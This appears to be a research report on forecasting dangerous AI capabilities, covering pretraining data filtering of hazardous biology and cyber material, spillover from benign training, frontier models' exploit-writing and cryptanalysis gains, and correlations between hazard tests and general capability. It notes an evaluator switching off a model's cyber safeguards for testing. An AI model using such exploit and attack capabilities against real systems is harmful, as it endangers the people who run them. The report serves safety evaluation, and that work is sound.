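| Keyword filter and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

MMLU is a test covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25% in every column. When the options were hidden, the model had to judge each possible answer without comparing it to the others.

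Conclusions about hazardous knowledge depend on whether the test showed the answer options. With the options hidden, the retained share was zero for the strict filter and about 7% for the two-stage filter. With the options shown, it was 57 or 58% for both filters. The retained share for general knowledge was over 90%.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models pick up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. On the full test, choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, but kept those that only two of the three could guess. Knowledge of ordinary biology may also help a model rule out implausible options, which would be real spillover. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. In the version with hidden options, even the unfiltered model beat chance by only 11 points,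 so a small remnant of knowledge would be hard to detect.

The strict filter removed a great deal of harmless text, so the low hazard scores under it could come partly from the loss of ordinary biology. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to delete only documents that it judged more likely hazardous than not, the filter removed just 0.94% of documents in the main stage, about a ninth as many as the strict filter. The two-stage filter in the table put back some of the text that the strict filter had removed, including nearly half of what the keywords had caught in the final stage, and the hazard scores barely changed. This favours the loss of specific hazardous knowledge as the explanation for the low scores, although the two-stage filter also erred towards deletion and probably still removed many documents on closely related topics.

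Other checks support the same interpretation. To test whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered model and the unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 practice documents in that format. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them remained. Further training on general encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' hazard scores, but it quickly restored knowledge that post-training had only suppressed. Bringing the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's level took more than ten times as much further training on the missing subject as undoing the suppression did, which suggests that the knowledge was largely absent, not just hidden.

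O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false documents about the hazardous subjects, including some filled with school-level cell biology. They expected scores to fall, but further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test questions. Benign biology training could likewise raise a hazard score without adding hazardous knowledge.

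The filtered models also did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another model had written from summaries of biology papers. The filter had removed the facts but not the general ability to read and use a technical passage. A model that can search the internet therefore needs less specific knowledge of its own, and benign training that makes it better at reading or research could increase what it can do with hazardous material.

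O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works for precise knowledge because models learn it from a small subset of training documents. They suggest that deleting a few documents doesn't prevent propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests, because these don't depend on precise facts. They use this distinction to explain why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to misuse. The conjecture covers knowledge and propensities but not practical skills, such as debugging a program or rescuing a failed experiment, which matter most for a capability map. A model could learn these skills from many ordinary documents.

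### Removing medicine but keeping biology

Rathi and Radford studied two harmless, related subjects, removing medicine from the training text while trying to keep biology. They chose harmless subjects because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They tried deleting whole documents and also tried token-level filtering, which deletes only the medical words and phrases within a document. For example, an article about greenhouse farming could stay in the training data without its sentence on food poisoning.

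This precision makes the experiment a better test of how much models learn about a subject from related ones. For the same loss of medical ability, token-level filtering harmed biology less than deleting documents did. After instruction training, the largest models with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two sets of questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. Token-level filtering lowered biology scores slightly and left other subjects unaffected. Reading biology evidently did not teach these models much medicine, even though a map based on subject matter would place the two fields close together.

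The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford estimated that, at 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token-level filtering had used about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For document filtering, the ratio was about 30. The 7,000 figure is approximate because it must come from extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series. Under the training rule the study followed, computing needs rise with the square of model size, so training the largest model took only about 900 times as much computing power as training the smallest.

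The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened as they grew, because the unfiltered models learned medicine faster. If larger models were good at working out medicine from biology, the gap should have shrunk. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, so some of the ability came from the remaining training data.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples found with a search tool. They also found that a small increase in the filter's error rate made it considerably less effective. These problems affect the test for spillover as well as the safeguard, because an evaluator who saw an ability return in a large model could not immediately tell whether it came from benign text or from hazardous data that got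 past the filter.

They also point out that their classifier looks for text about medical knowledge, which is only a stand-in for text that improves medical ability. Some documents may improve the ability without mentioning medicine. The experiment can show that such documents contribute little overall, but it cannot identify them.

### Viral proteins and model size

A third experiment, which varied both the filter and the size of the model, gives the clearest estimate of how much ability remains after filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of human language, by filling in missing amino acids. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and tried four filters. The widest filter removed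 all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

In one test, the models predicted which mutations would impair a protein. Maiwald and colleagues scored the predictions by their rank correlation with laboratory measurements, which is 1 if both rank the mutations in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The table shows how much the correlation rose between the smallest and largest models. The filter in this comparison removed all viral proteins but left their non-viral relatives.

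| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, even when their training data contained no viral proteins. In the simple forecast *H* = *a* + *bG*, this would appear as a hazard score that rises with general capability. But without viral proteins, the models showed only 36% of the usual improvement, so about two-thirds of it depended on having seen such proteins. The 36% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, and it comes from one training run at each model size.

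The average also hides large differences between virus families. In the largest model, filtering reduced the correlation by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV and by 0.018 for the influenza family. Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss only for the HIV family. The small loss for influenza does not establish strong spillover, because the model may have predicted that family poorly even without filtering. In a separate test of filling in missing amino acids, filtering tended to reduce performance most on the families that the unfiltered models predicted best.

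Filtering also worsened predictions of how well a virus functions more than predictions of whether its proteins remain stable. A plausible reason is that stability follows physical rules common to all proteins, which a model can learn from harmless ones, while how well a virus functions depends on facts specific to viruses. A map that scored how closely whole subjects are related would not capture this difference, because both predictions concern the same proteins.

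The narrower filters best support the idea that specific knowledge comes from a small part of the data. For the models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the training entries and the widest removed 4.8%, about 42 times as many. Yet the widest filter increased the models' error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did. When a filter removed only some virus families, the damage stayed mostly within those families, and training on one family did little to improve performance on another.

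Later training on allowed data produced some spillover. Maiwald and colleagues gave the largest model with the widest filter further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, whose proteins were unrelated to those in the further training, it closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead on the first set. Among removal experiments, this result is the closest to what an evaluator wants to forecast, because benign training improved an ability next to a hazardous one. It also shows why a low score after filtering isn't enough to determine what the model could do after later benign training.

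These models are very different from the systems that evaluators worry about, since they don't read scientific papers or plan experiments. Maiwald and colleagues also don't estimate how much biological risk the scores represent.

### Is cyber attack more prone to spillover?

If biology depends on specific facts, cyber attack may be more open to spillover because it uses ordinary programming skills. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026) provides some support for this. It studies a method that leaves hazardous knowledge in a model and teaches the model to refuse hazardous questions. When Lee, Han and Yun moved the method from biology to cybersecurity, they added harmless security material to the training. Their reason was that benign security knowledge "lies closer to the hazardous content" and that the model would otherwise refuse too many harmless questions.

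They give this as a reason for a design choice and do not measure it. It is plausible, because their search terms for hands-on hacking text include common C functions for printing text and allocating memory, which appear in all sorts of harmless programs. But the biology list also contains everyday laboratory terms, such as "plasmid" and "clone". Hazardous and ordinary biology questions also overlapped heavily in the internal representations of one of Lee and colleagues' models. On a two-dimensional plot of these representations, 43% of ordinary virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. They report no such figure for cybersecurity, so there is no measured difference between the two fields.

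If harmless and hazardous documents use the same words, a filter will confuse them more often, which makes removal difficult. But shared vocabulary does not mean that a model can learn to attack computers from the harmless documents. Medicine and biology share much of their vocabulary, and the models trained on biology still did badly at medicine.

A better argument for the difference is that a model needs to remember less for a cyber attack than for biology work. An attacker's model can often discover facts during the task by reading the target program's code or testing how the program responds. This resembles the test in which O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. A model planning a biology experiment cannot query a pathogen through a computer to learn its properties. General skill at reading code and testing ideas should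 therefore help more in cyber attacks than the equivalent skills do in biology.

The experiments with small models offer little support for this argument, since training on software engineering did not improve the models' results on hacking puzzles. The biology results also come mostly from factual questions, while the usual cyber tests require a model to complete a task, so the apparent difference between the fields could really be a difference between facts and skills. Benign training might help a model troubleshoot a laboratory experiment as much as it helps a model find a software flaw, and remembering the details of a known attack might depend on specific documents, just as remembering biological facts does.

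An experiment could separate these possibilities by removing security text from pre-training, keeping ordinary programming text, and testing the model on both factual questions and practical puzzles. A matching experiment in biology would also need practical tests. If scores on factual questions fell sharply in both fields but practical ability remained, a map should distinguish facts from skills before it distinguishes biology from cyber. If practical ability remained only in cyber, that would support the common view.

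No published study appears to have run the cyber half of this experiment, though selecting the text looks feasible. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, used a trained classifier to pick security documents out of a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens. The purpose was to add such text to a model's training, but a similar classifier could remove it. Deciding whether an article on defending a network counts as hazardous would be harder.

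*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to pre-training data as an effective way to limit knowledge of both cyber and biological attacks. For cyber, that claim is stronger than the removal experiments support. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, is more cautious. It leaves open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely intertwined with defensive security. In science, it cites successes with whole domains such as biology, but also failures with narrower topics and with one of OpenAI's downloadable models.

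Given the removal experiments, forecasters are justified in giving benign training little weight when the hazard test requires specialised facts. The experiments are much weaker evidence about an ordinary frontier model that has already been trained on some hazardous material. Further practice at coding or office work could make such a model more dangerous without teaching it any new facts, by improving how well it uses the facts it has.

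Casper and colleagues ask whether unsafe capabilities can emerge, in practical settings, from benign data that has passed a filter. They point to studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. Each piece of such information could pass a filter that checks documents one at a time. They note that the field has no practical theory for predicting which capabilities will emerge in the strongest models, and they call for experiments that make realistic changes to frontier models' training data and measure the effects.

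## Cyber capability in frontier models trained for coding

No developer appears to have published an experiment of that kind on a frontier model. The closest evidence is a gain that Anthropic noticed after training Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced in April 2026. The model was far better than its predecessors at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to make a system do something its owner forbids. Anthropic attributed the gain to general improvements, not to explicit training in exploits.

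### A sudden gain in writing exploits

The clearest comparison uses flaws that Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, all of which were fixed in the browser's next version. When Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to turn these flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times.

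A broader internal test covered about a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst failure a model could cause from each of roughly 7,000 starting points, on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report for Anthropic, gives similar results from two benchmarks built by university teams. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases, while no other model tested with the same software did so.

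Anthropic ran both benchmarks on its own models, but outside tests support the same conclusion. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025. AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, so this result does not show that the model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

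The gain is well documented, but Carlini and colleagues don't describe any experiment that varied the training and measured the effect on exploits, so its cause is unclear. Their statement rules out training aimed at exploits, but a model could still have read about security in its pre-training text or encountered security flaws in ordinary debugging tasks. Either would make the gain less surprising.

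They add that the same improvements made the model better at both fixing and exploiting flaws. Yet a month earlier Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Models had evidently been getting better at repair for some time without getting much better at exploits. If better coding drives both skills, it does not improve them at the same rate. The small models trained on software engineering, which gained no advantage on hacking puzzles, may have been too weak for the effect to appear.

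Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they cannot inspect the training data. Even reviewers with special access may be unable to publish what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of AI research, not cyber skill. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. A list of the training tasks behind a large gain in capability would probably raise the same concern.

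### Two skills inside one occupation

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general capability index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

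Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit flaws, and Epoch AI considers the advance in that skill clear. It is much less sure about progress in finding flaws. No public benchmark of finding flaws in source code is still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws organisations disclosed. In April, disclosures of serious flaws across 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262% above it. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to a programme in which partners searched their own software with the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

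Mythos Preview's results on curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, provide a partial check. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good at finding flaws, but it could also mean that curl had few flaws left.

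This uneven progress is a problem for a map of occupations, because finding flaws and exploiting them are both part of a penetration tester's job. Suppose a model's score at finding flaws goes from 80 to 84 and its score at exploiting them goes from 1 to 41 (invented numbers). A map with one entry for penetration testers can at best predict the average rise of 22 points, which is far too high for finding flaws and far too low for exploiting them. The average is also a poor guide to how the danger changes, because an attacker needs both skills. A model that finds flaws well but cannot exploit them leaves a novice with most of the hard work.

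Splitting the job into tasks would help only if the relatedness scores were right for each task. Programmers look for faults every day and almost never write exploits, so a task-overlap measure would probably rate ordinary coding as more closely related to finding flaws than to writing exploits. It would then wrongly predict a larger gain in finding flaws. The map could still be right about what coding practice teaches if models were already so good at finding flaws that they had little room to improve. An evaluator would therefore have to record each skill's starting level as well as its relatedness to the training.

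Even "exploiting flaws" may be too broad a category. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 abilities in five tiers. All the models that Cheng and colleagues compare could trigger the flaws they were given. Only recent models got further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably pass the next barrier.

### Cyber and software time horizons

If skill at software work drives skill at cyber attack, the two should grow at similar rates. Researchers compare them with time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured in skilled-human time. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with an estimate of how long an expert needs for each task. For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates this time to the chance of success. As Peters (2025) explains in a study that applied the method to hacking, the curve comes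 from item response theory:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − β))).

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, estimated by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and *a* sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which β equals θ. Its 80% horizon is shorter by a factor that depends only on *a*. If *a* is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate.

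| Tasks | Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Cyber | AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber | AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software | AISI, from METR's results | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Mostly software | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 50% | 3.6 months | 10.1 times |

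The closest comparison is between 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 for software, because both cover models since late 2024 at the same success rate and leave out Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives both figures. The difference is too small to matter, because leaving out any single model moves the cyber figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure. AISI's cyber estimate had also fallen from 8 months to 4.7 in three months.

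Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the cyber trend predicted. AISI can't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI keeps this limit low so that old and new models remain comparable.

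METR's latest figure of 3.6 months suggests that growth on its tasks has sped up too. The best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. AISI's figure of 4.7 months covers an earlier period, so comparing it with METR's would not show that cyber has fallen behind.

The growth rate of software time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The growth rate could still be biased if METR timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should.

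Levels are even harder to compare across fields. In 2025 Peters found that the best models succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take people six minutes. METR's equivalent figure for software tasks was about ten times longer. Peters estimated most of the task times with AI help and took others from the winning teams in hacking contests, who are faster than ordinary experts. Some of the tenfold gap therefore comes from differences in how the two studies measured human time.

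Similar growth rates do not show that coding skill causes cyber skill. Peters suggests that both trends have the same drivers, such as larger models, better training and more computing power during use. Separate training for each field could also produce the same pattern. Much of hacking is programming, so some similarity was likely whatever the training. The comparison would be better evidence about cause if a model had improved greatly at software while its general capability stayed the same, or the reverse.

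### Would a map have predicted the jump?

A capability map would have correctly predicted an increase in cyber capability, but so would extending AISI's cyber trend or assuming that new models are better than old ones at most things.

The size of the jump would have been much harder to forecast. The forecasting formula multiplies gains in related benign skills by a coefficient, *c*, estimated from earlier models. Before Mythos Preview, models had a success rate of nearly 0% at writing exploits unaided, despite years of progress in coding. An evaluator who estimated *c* from those results would have put it near zero and forecast almost no change.

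The trouble comes from adding up gains in a straight line when the task is a chain of steps. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, all of which have to work. If a model completes each step 70% of the time, it completes the whole chain in 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of attempts. If its reliability at each step rises to 90%, it completes the chain in 35% of attempts. A moderate improvement in the underlying skill thus produces a twelvefold rise in finished exploits. (The numbers are invented, and a real model can sometimes recover from a failed step.)

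AISI's range shows a similar contrast. The average number of steps completed, out of 32, rose 38%, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, while the share of attempts that completed the whole attack rose from zero to 3 in 10. Forecasters should therefore first predict progress on individual steps, or on a scale with no fixed floor or ceiling, such as Epoch AI's index, and then estimate what that progress means for whole attacks.

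Another of Anthropic's tests hardly shows a jump. SCONE-bench asks models to steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 recent cases. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. But the total that Anthropic's newest models could steal had been doubling every 0.7 months, and at that rate a 75% lead equals less than three weeks of progress. This is weak evidence against a jump, because with only 12 contracts, one or two valuable ones can account for most of the total. Still, the result shows that the apparent size of a jump depends heavily on the unit of measurement.

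Even on a suitable scale, a map could explain the extra 7 months only if Mythos Preview had made unusually large gains in related benign work. There is some hint that it had, since adding the model to METR's software results shortens AISI's estimate of the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. It was therefore probably ahead of the software trend too. An evaluator who had seen its coding scores first might have been less surprised by its exploits, but so might one who had seen only its general capability index, if that had risen by a similar amount.

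A map relates a course of training to a gain, but it can't predict when the gain will arrive, because that depends on when the developer does the training. The gain can also arrive between two versions of the same model. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved before training was complete, and later a newer one. The newer checkpoint finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the early one. It also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, but Epoch AI's index also puts the early checkpoint close to GPT-5.5 and the newer one well above it.

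Comparing two checkpoints of a model could provide the best available evidence for building a map. The checkpoints share the same initial training, so the difference between them comes from what the developer did in between. Anthropic could list that work, measure the gain in each benign skill, and compare those gains with the gain in exploits. It does not appear to have published such an analysis.

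### The attack on HAWK

Mathematical skill may also spill over into cyber attack. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

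The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a small version of the scheme, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme on July 29, 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of mathematics behind HAWK. Human guidance was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. But the model had access to published research, which had already proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack. It therefore combined specific knowledge from the literature with general skill at mathematics and experiment.

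Anthropic comes close to attributing the result to general mathematical ability. It lists several open problems that language models had recently solved, including the Jacobian conjecture, and concludes that "these same capabilities also have applications in the field of cryptography". That explains which ability the model used, but not what training produced it or whether any of that training involved codes and ciphers. The case is therefore weaker evidence of spillover than the Firefox result, for which Anthropic did say something about training.

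HAWK also shows why the penetration tester is an incomplete stand-in for cyber attack. Mythos Preview had earlier found flaws in encryption software, but those were mistakes programmers made when implementing sound methods. The weakness in HAWK was in the mathematics. Penetration testers rarely look for weaknesses of that kind, though some mathematicians do. An evaluator who gave codebreaking its own entry, linked closely to mathematics, could have predicted that training on proofs would increase this part of the hazard. A map with only the penetration tester would have made that training seem nearly irrelevant.

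In a related project, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then told the model that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and don't try. After that and a few more encouraging messages, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded no ability. Neither a map nor a general capability index can forecast a gain that comes from encouraging prompts.

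The attack on HAWK is also easier to check than the attack on weakened AES, because it runs from start to finish on a computer and anyone can see that it works. The attack on weakened AES is far too slow to run in full, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Mythos Preview could still test parts of its idea by computer as it worked, which may be enough for a model to make progress on a problem whose final answer is hard to verify.

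### Newer models and training on security

Cyber capability has continued to rise since Mythos Preview. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

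Outside testers found large but uneven gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra at finding unknown flaws in real systems. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, so Irregular's difficulty grades did not match that model's success rates. A forecast of the average gain would not have shown how much of the gain came from the easy challenges.

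On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on its hardest range so far. This network has stronger security controls than the 32-step range and, unlike that range, no way in planted by AISI. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures their capability rather than what they would do for an ordinary user.

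These results cannot count as evidence for spillover unless we know how OpenAI trained the models. Its account of Astra covers tests and safeguards but does not attribute the gain to any kind of training. Developers now have good commercial reasons to train models on security work, because companies want help finding and fixing their own security flaws. Such training would count as benign because its purpose is defence, but it would teach models much of what an attacker does. A rise in cyber attack skill would then be easy to foresee without a map of distant occupations.

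## How closely hazardous test scores follow general capability

If dangerous abilities simply rise with general capability, evaluators may also be able to foresee a gain that nobody trained for. They would need only one number for each model, its general capability score *G*. The formula *H* = *a* + *bG* would forecast the hazardous test score *H* for cyber attack, biology and persuasion, with different values of *a* and *b* for each hazard, and a map of related skills would add nothing to the forecast.

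### From a table of scores to one number

Suppose four models take a maths test and a coding test (all numbers invented).

| Model | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 70 |

Principal component analysis reduces such a table to a few weighted sums, called components. The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale. The two sets of scores here are equally spread out, so the analyst only needs to subtract the averages, 50 for maths and 40 for coding. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, and here it weights the two tests equally. Model A is 30 points below average on both tests, so its total is −60. Model D's total is +60, and B and C both get 0. This component accounts for 90% of the variation in the table. The second component, the gap between a model's coding and maths results, accounts for the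 other 10%.

The second component's 10% can reflect real differences between models. B and C have identical general scores, but B scores 20 points higher than C at coding and 20 points lower at maths. Only the second component captures this difference. If practice at coding also improves a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, B is the more dangerous of the two.

A large first component also adds little to the finding that the tests correlate. If every pair among *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. That share is 90% for two tests that correlate at 0.8 and 73% for ten tests that correlate at 0.7.

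This calculation needs a score for every model on every test, but real tables have many gaps. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore uses item response theory. It fits the same kind of curve that METR uses for time horizons, but estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores instead of from human working time. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the analyst looks for the capability values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. If the curve's steepness parameter is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. Two models can therefore get comparable numbers even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests together.

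The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. When it was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### One general factor or several

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made an early attempt to forecast model performance from a few capability measures in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They analysed the scores of 77 open base models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning (it emphasised mathematics and coding) and the third as programming.

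They then used the components to predict results on harder tasks. Leaving out a transformation that keeps scores between 0 and 100%, the forecast is

*H* = *a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃,

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the model's scores on the three components. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues closely predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, and they identified programming ability as the driver. This gives some support to the idea behind a capability map, since a specific skill helped to predict a different kind of work. It also raises the standard a map has to meet, because three components calculated from public test scores might do the same job without any data on occupations.

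Later analyses found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used answers to individual questions from six benchmarks and found three factors: quantitative reasoning, practical common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. The third comes mostly from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, so it may reflect that test more than a general ability. The *ADELE technical blog* links such conflicts to test sets that don't cover the full range of abilities.

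The share of variation that one component explains also depends on which models are compared. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024, when developers began to train models for long reasoning. The fall could mean that models have become more specialised, which would leave more variation for a map of skills to explain. But the last group contains only four models. Their scores can vary in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

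Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between pairs in different categories. Sharing a subject evidently raises the correlation, but the difference of 0.11 is small compared with the correlation between benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation in benchmark scores that a general factor leaves unexplained. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in the data behind the index. The second was only borderline significant, and it separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from those with the opposite profile. The five highest-scoring models on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4. This matches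 Anthropic's focus on agentic coding at the time, and suggests that a developer's training priorities can affect scores in ways the general factor doesn't capture.

The general factor could be so large for either of two reasons, and benchmark results look much the same under both. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them at once.

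A map can help only if training on one skill improves some others more than the rest. If one ability determines performance on every skill, spillover reaches every hazardous capability, and the general index predicts it without a map. If abilities are entirely separate, a hazardous capability increases only when someone trains for it, so there is no spillover to predict.

### Correlations with tests of hazards

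In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared the general capability of 26 chat models with their scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues later used its biology questions to test filtered models. The general capability score is the first principal component of results on 12 benchmarks. The published correlations are negative because the paper counts more correct WMDP answers as less safe. With the signs reversed, general capability correlates with hazardous knowledge at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Training compute correlates more strongly with the biology results, at 0.91.

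For persuasion there are newer figures. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran published persuasion tests on 15 models and compared the rankings with a capability score based on two general benchmarks. These are the results for the eight tests they considered reliable:

| What the model had to do | Correlation with general capability |
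|---|---|
| Win another model over to a subjective claim | 0.90 |
| Write a rationale for a debate argument | 0.65 |
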